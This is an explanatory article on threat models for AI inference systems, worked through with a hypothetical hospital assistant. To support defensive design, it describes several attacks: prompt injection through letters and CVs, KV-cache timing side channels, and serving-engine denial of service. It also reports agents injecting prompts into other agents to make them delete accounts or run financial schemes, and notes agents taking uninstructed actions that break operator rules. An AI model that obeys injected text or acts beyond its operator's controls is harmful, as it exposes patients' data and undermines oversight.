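# Threat models and abuse cases for AI inference systems

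## What is a threat model, and what is an AI inference system?

A threat model is a written account of a system, what can go wrong with it, what its builders do about those problems, and what they assume or leave out. An AI inference system uses a trained model to answer requests. It includes the model and everything around it that receives requests, builds prompts, runs the model, filters the output, calls other software and keeps records. In AI, "inference" means using a model after training.

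The activity is easiest to grasp from the questions it tries to answer. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners give four:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good enough job?

The answer to the first question is a description of the system, usually with a diagram. The answer to the second is a list of threats, which checklists such as STRIDE help people draw up. The third requires a decision about each threat. The fourth is a review, and its wording varies. Shostack, who devised the questions, also signed the Manifesto, but *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) leaves out the word "enough" and asks "Did we do a good job?" The word is useful because no team can list everything that might go wrong. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a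 draft from the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes the web's technical standards, acknowledges this limit in its five-question version, which asks whether the analysis is good enough for the current stage of the work.

### One request, from the question to the log

A hypothetical hospital group runs an assistant for its patients and staff. The hospital wrote the application but not the model, which an outside provider hosts and also rents to other customers. The assistant can send email and read letters in patients' files through a search index. Family doctors, insurers and other outside correspondents never log in, but they matter too because their letters enter the index and they receive emails that the assistant writes.

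A nurse asks the assistant what the heart clinic wrote about a patient's tablets, and tells it to email the new dose to the patient's family doctor.

The application receives the request, checks who the nurse is and which files she may open, then searches the index and fetches the matching letters. In the next step, prompt assembly, it joins the hospital's standing instructions, a description of the email tool, the nurse's question and the letters into a single text, the prompt. Developers seldom write each prompt from scratch; *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026), a paper on defences for such systems, cites evidence that real applications fill in reusable templates. Software then splits the prompt into tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes.

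The prompt travels from the hospital to the provider's gateway, which sits between the customers and a pool of serving engines, each with its own graphics processors. The gateway has to pick an engine for the prompt. *Lodestar* (2026) describes gateways that keep an index of the prompt openings each engine has already processed, so that they can send a request to an engine that has already processed its opening.

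The serving engine is the program that keeps the processors supplied with work. It admits and schedules requests, manages memory and handles the output, according to *LLM-Emu* (2026). Because idle processors are expensive, it runs many requests in one batch, so the nurse's question may share a batch with requests from companies unrelated to the hospital. Each instance of the engine holds a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and splits them across several processors if one is too small. The model first processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the reply ("prefill"), then produces the rest one token at a time ("decode").

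During prefill, the engine computes two lists of numbers for every token, its key and value vectors, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The engine stores these vectors in the key-value cache to avoid computing them again, and *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) treats this technique as central to fast inference. *Simple is Better* (2026) calls serving "stateful" because the vectors stay in memory after the reply has finished, and the engine can reuse them for a later prompt with the same opening. Every prompt from the hospital opens with the same standing instructions, so an engine can process those once and skip them next time.

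On its way back, the reply passes through an output filter. The provider, the hospital or both may run the filter, which blocks or changes text that breaks their rules. It operates outside the model and does not change the model's weights.

So far the model has produced only text. If part of that text is a request to send an email, written in an agreed format, the application reads it and calls the email tool. The application can then put the result into a new prompt, and the process starts again.

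Both the hospital and the provider keep logs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C advises developers to log enough to notice suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs. Attackers usually need several tries, and a run of failed tool calls can reveal them early. The drawback for a hospital is that the logs will then also contain patients' letters.

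### The vocabulary

An *asset* is anything of value that the system should protect. Assets include the letters, the provider's model weights, and a patient's interest in getting the right dose. W3C counts safety and reputation as assets alongside data and keys. A hospital that listed only its data would overlook threats to the patient's dose.

A *threat* is something that may happen and would do harm if it did, such as a patient's letter reaching a stranger. Definitions vary, and the *threat* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects more than twenty, including one that equates a threat with the likelihood of a harmful event. Most of them tie a threat to some violation of an information system, such as unauthorized access, disclosure or denial of service. W3C's definition has no such limit. *From Brussels to Geneva* (W3C, 2026) gives the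 example of a digital identity system that is secure and works as designed, yet shuts out a person who is entitled to a public service and cannot obtain the credentials for it. A patient who cannot use the assistant, at a hospital that has closed its telephone line, would be in the same position. W3C would include this in the threat model even though nobody has attacked the system, but a team that used the usual NIST wording probably would not.

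NIST defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. If the hospital's email tool accepts any address, that is a vulnerability, and the threat occurs when the letter is sent to the wrong address as a result.

A system's *attack surface* is every point where someone can put something into it, get something out of it or observe it. (NIST's glossary defines the term by entering, causing an effect and extracting data.) The hospital's postal scanning desk is on its attack surface because anyone who can mail a letter can put text into the index.

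A *trust boundary* is a line in the diagram where parties or components with different privileges meet. The nurse's prompt crosses one when it leaves the hospital's network for the provider's gateway. W3C advises authors to draw the data flow first, then add the boundaries. If there are none, they should ask whether everything in the diagram has the same privileges or whether the diagram is missing something.

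An *abuse case*, the counterpart of a use case, describes a sequence in which someone uses the system to cause harm. In W3C's example of a payment feature, the use case is a customer who confirms a payment of 10 dollars, and the abuse case is a merchant who shows the customer 10 dollars and later claims approval for 100. In one abuse case at the hospital, someone posts a letter with a hidden instruction for the assistant to forward the patient's file. When a nurse asks for a summary of recent letters, the assistant emails the file to the letter's author.

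A *response* is what people decide to do about a threat. They may remove it, reduce it, pass it to another party or accept it. The hospital could reduce the threat of misdirected email by having a staff member approve each message. A *remaining threat* is what is still possible after the response. For example, someone at the end of a night shift might approve a message without reading it.

The term *threat model* also has a narrower meaning, which is easy to confuse with the first. In research papers, a section with that heading often contains little more than assumptions about the adversary. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026), which looks for bugs in serving engines, is typical. The paper assumes that attackers control the content and timing of their own requests but cannot see the server's private state or choose their victims. Those assumptions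 are enough to judge an experiment, but a hospital that published nothing more would leave most of the four questions unanswered.

### What differs from ordinary software

Much of the request's path would look familiar to anyone who runs a large website. The prompt would not.

Engineers can keep instructions and data apart in ordinary software. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and careless sites ran them. Parameterised queries fixed this by passing the visitor's input in a form that the database engine can never interpret as a command. Operating systems do something similar by keeping code in memory that programs can execute but not write to, and data in memory that they can write to but not execute (*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, 2026). A language model has no equivalent separation. All tokens in a prompt go through the same attention mechanism, the part of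 the model that relates tokens to one another, and *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) builds on the fact that nothing in that mechanism distinguishes an instruction from a piece of data.

This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Neither the applicant nor someone who writes a letter to the hospital needs access to the system that reads their text.

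Developers can partly address this by putting markers around the letter and labeling it untrusted. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) regards such labels as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary, since the model may still act on the text inside them. Other methods train the model to distinguish instructions from data. LLMON wraps every instruction and every piece of data in its own typed block with an identifier, and trains the model to carry out only the instructions that an explicit call names. An earlier method, StruQ, gives instructions and data separate channels. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* points out that StruQ needs a retrained model and a changed interface, and people who rent a model from someone else, as the hospital does, may be unable to get either.

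David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that attacks on databases were. Training does not change that judgment, because it makes a model likely to respect the separation between instructions and data but cannot guarantee it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that even with perfect separation, hostile data can do damage through the values that an assistant passes to its tools. For example, a forged letter from the heart clinic could give a false dose without containing any instruction, and the assistant would read it correctly and email the false dose to the family doctor.

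The forged letter also shows why validating input, as web developers do, helps less here. Validation rejects input that doesn't match the expected format, but the forged letter does match it. David C warns that blocking known phrases helps little more, because an attacker can reword a malicious instruction in endless ways.

Harmful requests can be well formed at the level of the serving engine too. The attacker in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* has no special access and sends only valid requests, but times and cancels them so that they overlap with other users' requests. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) also assumes that the attacker is a legitimate user of a shared service. Such a user can exploit response times. If customers share one key-value cache, a reply that starts unusually soon suggests that someone else has recently sent a prompt with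 the same opening, as *Where the Savings Go* (2026) explains. An attacker can therefore guess a text, send it and measure how soon the reply starts.

This is harder than it sounds for an outsider, who would need the hospital's standing instructions word for word, because in the common kind of cache the guess has to match from the first token. The provider can also include an account-specific value in the cache's lookup keys, so that one customer's prompts never match another's. But *Where the Savings Go* notes that this does not isolate users who share an account. If the hospital has a single account, its patients and staff all share it, and the application supplies the standing instructions for all of them. A patient who times the responses might then be able to tell that someone has recently asked a particular question.

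### Standards, and which parts of them bind

A standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out how to make or do something, so that products from different makers work together or reach the same level of quality. To check a company's claim that it conforms to a standard, people need to know which sentences are requirements. These sentences are the normative text, which an implementer must follow to claim conformance. The rest is informative text, such as explanations, examples and warnings. In a standard for assistants like the hospital's, "the system shall obtain a person's approval before it sends an email" would be normative. "Attackers may hide instructions in incoming letters" would be informative, because it states a fact that developers should know but doesn't require them to do anything.

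The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses "normative" a little more widely. Its drafting rules, as quoted by MEF, an industry association for network services, define normative elements to include recommendations and statements as well as requirements. Only the requirements, which use the verb "shall", are compulsory. MEF adds that there is much confusion between "normative" and "requirement". The narrower sense is the useful one for threat models, because the practical question is whether a threat model obliges anyone to act.

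The response to a threat may impose requirements on implementers. In W3C's example, an attacker on the network alters a request before it reaches the browser, and the specification can address this by requiring browsers to offer the feature only over secure connections. W3C wants the threat model to link the threat to that requirement, rather than just call the threat "mitigated", so that readers can see what implementers have to do.

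Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that "Super Intelligence" or "SI" is replacing "AI" in US federal documents under an executive order of 29 September 2026. The order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), keeps the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence.

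## Who is the attacker assumed to be?

Someone who can only mail letters to the hospital and never sees what the assistant does with them is much less dangerous than someone who also has a patient's login. A team therefore has to describe the attackers it assumes before it can say which threats matter. Readers who reject that description will also reject most of the conclusions.

### The parts of the description

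Researchers usually describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capabilities (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*).

The *goal* is the harm the attacker wants to do. Researchers sort goals into confidentiality (learning something secret), integrity (making particular outputs wrong while the rest still work) and availability (making the system useless). Someone who hides an instruction in a letter to obtain a patient's file attacks confidentiality, while someone who forges a dose attacks integrity.

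An attacker may need only rough *knowledge* of the system. Grosse and colleagues note that someone attacking an image classifier may need only some images similar to those it was trained on. Similarly, anyone who has received one letter from the heart clinic knows what a forged one should look like.

An attacker's capabilities, or *access*, are what they can change and what they can observe, and small differences in access matter. In an evasion attack, for example, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. The "white-box" version requires the model's weights, which few outsiders have, while the "black-box" version requires only the ability to submit inputs and, in some variants, see the results.

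Many black-box attacks work by trial and error, so the *number of queries* can determine whether an attack is feasible. *Money and skill* can also affect feasibility. Grosse and colleagues want cost to be a standard part of the description because attackers act only when they expect to gain more than they spend.

Finally, a threat model states *what the attacker cannot do*. Rescorla and Korver (2003) write in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* that a threat model serves to identify the threats that concern the designers and to explicitly rule others out of scope. Ruling threats out is necessary because an attacker with enough determination and resources could break nearly every system.

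The hospital might summarize its assumptions about the letter writer as follows. The attacker wants a particular patient's file. They know that the hospital uses an assistant and know what a clinic letter looks like, but they don't know the assistant's standing instructions. They can add a few letters a week to the index and will spend little more than postage. They have no login and cannot see the assistant's replies unless the assistant emails one to them.

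The assumption in the last sentence that the attacker "has no login" needs checking, because it is safe only if something enforces it. The hospital would have to verify people before giving them accounts, and even then a patient with a grudge would already have a login.

### One assumption, opposite conclusions

Suppose the hospital encrypts its connection to the provider, and an attacker can record and alter everything on the network between them. Suppose also that the provider is honest, using prompts only to answer them, and that nobody has broken into its machines. The hospital can then conclude that the letters stay confidential, because the attacker sees only scrambled data. The software at either end will also detect any alteration.

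If the provider is no longer assumed to be honest, the conclusion reverses, even though the diagram, the software and the attacker on the network stay the same. The encryption ends at the provider, because an ordinary serving engine needs the readable prompt to compute a reply. The provider can therefore read every letter that the assistant retrieves, and stronger encryption on the line would not change that.

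Assuming that the provider is dishonest changes other judgments too. Full logs, which are useful at an honest provider, give a dishonest one a second archive of patients' letters. Human approval of emails also becomes weaker. A staff member can spot a wrong address, but if the provider has changed the dose in a reply, only a comparison with the original letter would reveal it.

To protect the letters from the provider, the hospital would have to remove identifying details before sending them, run a model on its own machines, or use a private inference service designed to keep its operator from reading requests. Each option adds expense or inconvenience, and the hospital would have little reason to use any of them if the provider were certain to be honest.

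"Dishonest" is also too narrow a word. The letters are exposed even if a well-meaning provider has an intruder on its servers, receives a court order, or has a commercial interest in its customers' data. The likelihood of each depends on the company and the country it operates in, so the hospital cannot determine it from its own diagram.

### The Internet threat model

The honest-provider version resembles an assumption that has shaped internet security for decades. Rescorla and Korver's guidelines are also known as RFC 3552, their number in the document series of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols. The guidelines' lasting contribution here is their description of the attacker, known as the Internet threat model.

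Rescorla and Korver assume that the attacker has nearly complete control of the communications channel and can read, remove or change any message, or forge a new one, without detection. A forged message may even appear to come from a trusted machine. They also assume that the end systems, meaning the computers that exchange the messages, are uncompromised, because protecting against an attack when one end is already compromised is "extraordinarily difficult". They add that designers can still limit the damage in that case.

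The attacker is deliberately assumed to be stronger than many real ones. A passive attacker only reads traffic, which is enough to steal a password sent unencrypted. An active attacker writes to the network. Some active attackers are "blind", meaning they can send forged messages but never see the responses.

The letter writer in the hospital example fits the last category, the blind attacker, who can put text in front of the model but gets nothing back. The email tool changes this, because the writer can include an instruction to email them the reply. If the hospital allowed the assistant to write only to addresses already on file, most letter writers would be blind again. They could still do harm by forging a dose, but they could no longer have a file emailed to them.

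#### Where the model fails for inference

The assumption that end systems are sound is harder to justify for inference in several places, most obviously at the provider. The provider's gateway is an endpoint of the network connection, so the Internet threat model treats it as sound. A hospital that adopted this threat model without examining it would therefore be assuming that its provider is honest, without having decided to.

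Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *Internet Threat Model Evolution*, raised this objection for internet services generally. They regard the 2003 model as still valid but no longer sufficient alone, partly because it succeeded. As encryption spread, attackers moved to easier targets, such as the supply chain, people's devices, and central services that hold information about many users and that governments can coerce. Arkko and Farrell want designers to consider endpoints that are compromised or malicious, or whose interests differ from their users'. Their text was a working draft that expired in May 2021, so it does not carry the IETF's authority. Their arguments still fit inference well, because a large model provider is one of these central services. Their main remedy, to avoid disclosing information in the first place, also fits. For example, the hospital could send the two relevant paragraphs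 of a letter instead of the whole file.

The Internet threat model, which consists of two ends and a channel, also leaves out the provider's other customers, who are strangers sharing one of the ends. Arkko and Farrell mention Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that exposed secrets on machines running several customers' software, as an example of how sharing can leak information. A shared key-value cache can leak information through timing even without such a flaw.

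Retrieved text is the hardest case because every machine involved may be uncompromised. Rescorla and Korver divide communications security into confidentiality, data integrity and peer entity authentication (knowing that the other party is who you think it is). A letter with a hidden instruction can satisfy all three if it came from the person whose name is on it, nobody altered it on the way, and nobody else read it. The attack happens after the letter has been delivered securely, when the model reads the text.

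The receiving end is also a chain of components, from the index to the email tool. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) calls it "trust inheritance" when a later component accepts an earlier one's output without checking it. Schwarz tested commercial models with text alone, without connecting them to real tools, so the paper is better evidence of how models interpret inputs than of damage in a finished system. The term is still useful for the hospital. If the email tool accepts an address because the model supplied it, and the model took the address from a letter, the tool has in effect trusted whoever wrote the letter.

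A threat model for inference can keep the Internet threat model's assumption that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network. It should replace the assumption that the endpoints are uncompromised with a separate decision about each party and component.

### The main attackers

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists seven attackers in a table, with the access, typical attacks and relevant defences for each. They are a person who sends prompts, a person who sends many prompts and learns from the replies, an author of outside content, a person who corrupts training data, a contributor of fine-tuning data or model updates, a supply-chain attacker, and an insider or operator. A slightly different division is more useful for a hospital that rents a model. It combines the attackers who act before the model goes into service, separates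 the insider from the provider, and adds states and other tenants.

| Attacker | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Send prompts under their own login and read the replies | Cannot see the standing instructions, the weights or other patients' files |
| User with a large query budget | Do the same thousands of times, adjusting each attempt to the last reply | Rate limits, if these also cover people with several accounts |
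| Author of retrieved content | Put text into the index, for example by post | Has no login and usually sees no replies |
| Another tenant | Send requests to the same engines and time the answers | Cannot read the engine's memory directly |
| Supplier | Alter a model, a software package or a tool before installation | May have no access once the system is running |
| Insider | Read logs and files or change settings with a legitimate account | Needs colleagues' approval for some actions and leaves records |
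| Provider | Read and alter every prompt and reply | Contracts and law, or protected hardware |
| State | Combine any of the above with legal orders and long preparation | Its own priorities |

The ordinary user and the user with a large budget have the same access and differ only in persistence, but they call for different defences. The survey lists refusal training and output filters against the ordinary user. The user with a large budget may search automatically for a string that defeats the refusals, or try to copy the model from its answers. Against these attacks, the survey lists throttling and the detection of unusual activity. A limit of a hundred prompts a day would hardly affect a typical user but could stop such a search, provided that the attacker cannot open many accounts.

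Retrieved content can be written by software as well as by people. A public comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington (FDD, 2026), reports findings that some deployed agents had injected prompts into others and made them delete their own accounts or run financial manipulation schemes. If insurers use their own assistants to write to the hospital, some of the messages it receives will come from software that someone else may control. The survey's defences against this attacker include lists of approved sources, labels that record where a text came from, and least privilege, which means giving the assistant only the access its task requires. A list of approved sources would stop an unknown sender, but it would stop a forged letter from the heart clinic only if the hospital could tell it from a real one.

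The survey's table has no row for another tenant as the attacker, although the survey counts leakage between users among the privacy harms. A threat model copied from the table would omit this attacker. That matters because the hospital cannot vet the provider's other customers, and only the provider can isolate the hospital from them.

Suppliers act early, sometimes years before the hospital buys anything. The survey separates people who corrupt training data, people who contribute fine-tuning data or updates, and people who tamper with finished models, packages or tools. A hospital can do little about the first group except choose its provider carefully, but it can check the origin of the packages it installs itself.

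The survey puts insiders and operators in one row and recommends separation of duties, audit logs, access control, approval workflows and key management for both. These controls work against a rogue employee because someone else in the company runs them. They do very little against the company itself, since the provider keeps its own audit logs and appoints its own approvers. A threat model that lists "insider or operator" once, with those controls, probably addresses only the insider. The hospital also has two sets of insiders to consider, its own and the provider's.

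A state differs from the other attackers because it can act through them. It can order a provider to hand over data, recruit an employee or compromise a supplier. Whether the provider is honest may then depend on which government can give it orders.

Attackers also combine these roles. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* gives the example of an attacker who starts as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits until a system retrieves it, and uses the resulting behaviour to gain more access. Similarly, a patient could send the hospital a letter and then ask the assistant about it. The replies would show which wordings work, so the patient would no longer be a blind attacker. If the hospital examined users and letter writers separately, it would underestimate both.

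### Do researchers assume too much?

Researchers choose adversary assumptions partly for convenience, and an attack that works in a paper may need access that nobody outside the laboratory has. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about what third parties could see, change and submit. They compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

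Third parties often had little access to respondents' systems. About 33 percent of respondents let third parties submit queries and see the outputs, but gave them neither the training data nor the model. Another 25 percent gave third parties none of this access. White-box evasion was possible for only 4.1 percent of respondents' systems, or 34.6 percent without the requirement for the model's weights.

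The gap was widest for query budgets. In 25 of 40 papers on stealing a model through its answers, the attack needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12 percent of respondents set a limit in that range. Most systems for which respondents gave a figure allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. The pattern was similar for poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker altered 10 to 30 percent of the data, but fewer than 11 percent of respondents took that share of their data from public sources.

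Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, but they also found that every attack they examined was possible against some real systems. The mismatch in query budgets is smaller than it first appears, because an attack that needs 100 queries also works on systems with no limit. Counting those systems, nearly 29 percent of respondents' systems were open to such an attack. They also warn that a security assessment should not rely on a setting that is easy to change. For example, a threat model that excluded persistent users because of a query limit would be wrong once the operator raised the limit.

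The survey has limits that matter more now than when it appeared. The answers are self-reported and cover only the routes into a system that its builders knew about. The sample leans towards Europe and North America. The survey excluded people who said they worked only with something like ChatGPT, and it did not cover prompt injection. A hospital that rents a language model and feeds it letters is close to the kind of user it left out. The figures are good evidence that academic assumptions and industrial practice had diverged by mid-2023, but weak evidence about how much access an attacker has to an assistant today, when anyone who can send a document may be able to reach the model.

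Respondents who knew more about AI security did not give third parties measurably less access, and this result will probably stay valid for longer. The paper suggests that business models or the type of application may decide who gets access. If so, the hospital's security team should ask what the managers have promised to patients and insurers before it writes down what outsiders cannot do.

### Money, people and time

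A teenager and an intelligence agency can both open an account, so access alone does not distinguish them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a US research organisation, graded attackers by the resources behind a single operation and called the grades operational capacity levels. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprinted the definitions unchanged in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting the know-how behind AI models.

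| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own tools, no access |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has fewer resources but significant access |
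| OC4 | Leading state group, standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5 | Most capable state, top priority | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

With these levels, a team can write "we defend against OC3 but not OC4" instead of the vaguer "we defend against sophisticated attackers". RAND put syndicates and insiders together in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The measures overlap only partly, however, so a company that can keep out ten professional criminals could still lose its model to one unhappy researcher.

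RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each attack method was at each level, from 1 to 5. Each rating describes one operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. For example, if 100 independent attempts each have a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, so a low rating for one attempt does not mean that a popular target is safe.

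The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 but much less about states. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that most of the highly resourced attacks they knew of had never become public. The budgets can also be misleading for states, because a browser flaw may cost half a million dollars to find, but a state that already has one can reuse it at little extra cost.

The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated several methods as feasible even for the weakest attackers (OC1), including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees, social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) and compromised software packages. These methods succeed mainly because of defenders' mistakes. A hospital should therefore close its former employees' accounts before it worries about foreign intelligence.

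However, RAND designed the scale for the theft of model weights, and it fits the hospital's letters less well. Posting a letter costs almost nothing, so the letter writer is an OC1 attacker by budget, no matter how much harm the letter does. This attacker is limited by not knowing the assistant well and not seeing its replies, but both limits are easy to overcome with a patient's login. The definitions also depend on the number of people, and capable AI agents may let one person do work that used to need several. A threat model that uses the levels should therefore state the attacker's access separately.

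Designing a system to resist the strongest attacker limits what it can be used for. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that could protect models from the most advanced states, using strict partitions and connections that carry data in one direction only. Because these facilities have limited connectivity, fixed software and few people allowed inside, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit a hospital assistant that has to read today's post and email family doctors.

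### When providers have to name their attackers

Measure 6.1 of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires each signatory that develops the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to define a "Security Goal", which specifies the threat actors its security measures are intended to protect against. The goal must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, and take account of its models' current and expected capabilities. The signatory then adopts measures that meet the goal, and may phase them in as its models become more capable.

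The signatory also reports the goal to the EU's AI Office and explains how its measures meet it. The code mentions RAND's report on model weights as an example of guidance the measures might align with. It does not require signatories to use RAND's levels, so "insider threats" might mean a careless contractor in one report and a recruited spy in another. The code is more specific about the measures against insiders, for which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, counts four requirements, beginning with background checks on employees and contractors.

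The required list does not name states. They fall under "other expected threat actors", so each company decides whether it expects them. A company could exclude them openly, and the AI Office would then know. Signing the Code is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that providers may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026.

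The Security Goal would help the hospital less than its name suggests. It is meant to protect models from theft, unauthorised release and unauthorised access, not to protect patients' letters, although many of the same measures would protect both. The code also exempts a model from the whole security commitment if a more capable model has publicly downloadable weights. This exemption makes sense for model theft, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but any medical letters the provider processes with that model would be worth just as much to a thief.

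The hospital may not see the goal. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, signatories give the full report to the AI Office but publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove details that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets. A hospital that wants to know whether its provider defends against insiders, other tenants or states should address this in the contract.

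### Harm without an attacker

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, also identifies a source of harm that involves no attacker, in which AI agents take significant actions that break an operator's rules or controls without direction from the operator or an adversary. The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, so a threat model needs a separate entry for uninstructed actions.

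## Where can an inference system be attacked?

An attacker can do harm only where they can reach the system or observe it. To find those places, a team draws a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. *Outside parties* send or receive data but are beyond the team's control, *processes* change data, *stores* hold it, and *data flows* are the arrows between them. The team then draws the trust boundaries as dashed lines across the arrows and lists every entry, exit and observable signal.

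### The hospital assistant's diagram

The hospital assistant has 3 outside parties (patient, staff member, outside correspondent), 5 processes (application, gateway, serving engine, output filter, email tool), 4 stores (letter index, key-value cache, weights, logs) and 13 data flows. In this version, the provider runs the output filter. A question and its answer count as one flow, and the hospital's and the provider's logs count as one store with one flow into it.

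| Flow | Between | What it carries | Boundary it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient and application | Questions and replies | Hospital's edge |
| 2 | Staff member and application | Questions, approvals and replies | Hospital's edge |
| 3 | Outside correspondent to letter index | Letters | Hospital's edge |
| 4 | Letter index to application | Retrieved letters | Outsiders' text joins instructions |
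| 5 | Application to gateway | Prompts | Provider's edge |
| 6 | Gateway to serving engine | Prompts | None |
| 7 | Weights to serving engine | The model | None |
| 8 | Serving engine and key-value cache | Keys and values | Between the provider's customers |
| 9 | Serving engine to output filter | Unfiltered replies | None |
| 10 | Output filter to application | Filtered replies | Provider's edge |
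| 11 | Application to email tool | Address and text | Text becomes action |
| 12 | Email tool to outside correspondent | Emails | Hospital's edge |
| 13 | Processes to logs | Records | None |

Flow 2 crosses a boundary even though staff work inside the building, because the application can open files that a particular nurse is not allowed to open.

A network engineer would probably draw only the boundaries at the hospital's edge and the provider's edge, which six flows cross. The other three boundaries are easier to overlook because they have no firewall. Flow 4 crosses one because it carries text written by strangers, even though it comes from the hospital's own database. Flow 8 crosses another because the store it uses may also hold other customers' data, even though the flow stays on the provider's machines. Flow 11 crosses the third because it passes model-written text to a program that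 will act on it on the hospital's behalf.

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) analysed a similar healthcare assistant. They drew eight security boundaries and treated every flow that crossed one as a possible route of attack. Many of the threats they found converged on a few paths and shared choke points, although they found this by modelling the system, not by attacking a running one. Applying their rule to the hospital's system gives nine flows to examine first. The other four may also be unsafe. For example, the weights in flow 7 came from a supplier, and the diagram doesn't show that earlier step.

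Questions and letters are the obvious inputs, but weights and software also enter the system when someone installs them. Information leaves through replies, emails and whatever people can read in the logs. Signals are harder to list. *Where the Savings Go* includes the arrival time of each piece of output, usage figures, status codes, headers and billing records among the things that a provider's customer can observe. Someone on the network can also see the size and timing of encrypted messages. Other customers and network observers could exploit these signals, but they don't appear in the diagram because they exchange no data with the assistant when it works normally.

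The diagram also depends on choices the hospital could change. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and examines how design choices alter a system's threats. These choices include where prompts come from, what the model can access, who shares the infrastructure, and whether the model keeps learning from use. If the hospital's model learned from past conversations, the diagram would need a fourteenth flow, from the logs to the weights, and one patient's questions could influence the answers others receive.

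### Prompt assembly and retrieved text

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats prompt assembly as a security boundary. It advises teams to regard every point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. Microsoft gives no measurements to support this advice, but the hospital's diagram does support it, because a letter that came in from outside weeks ago looks like the hospital's own data by the time the application fetches it.

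Files can leak at this step without any hostile text. If the application searches the whole index without checking the nurse's permissions, the model may receive another patient's letter. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* points out that a well-behaved model does not prevent this, because the fault is in the search.

How often a hidden instruction in a letter succeeds depends on the model, the wording and the tools the assistant can use, so the hospital would have to test its own assistant. Another weakness of prompt assembly is its predictable wording. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a service whose users share a key-value cache. An attacker who knew an application's prompt template recovered another user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests in total.

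Disclosing a template can be harmful on a shared cache, even though the template contains no personal data, because an attacker who knows all the text around a blank only has to guess what fills it.

### The query interface

Operators usually defend the query interface by checking who users are, rejecting malformed requests and limiting how many requests each user can send. The limits also slow down anyone who tries to copy a model by querying it many times. Operators who rely on these measures assume that a valid request within the limits has very little effect on other users.

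*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* describes automated 8-hour searches against two widely used serving engines, vLLM and SGLang, with a small model. On vLLM, the researchers found a combination of documented, valid settings that multiplied other users' wait for the first token by 1,361 and then stalled their requests completely. With that increase, a reply that normally starts after a tenth of a second would take more than two minutes to start.

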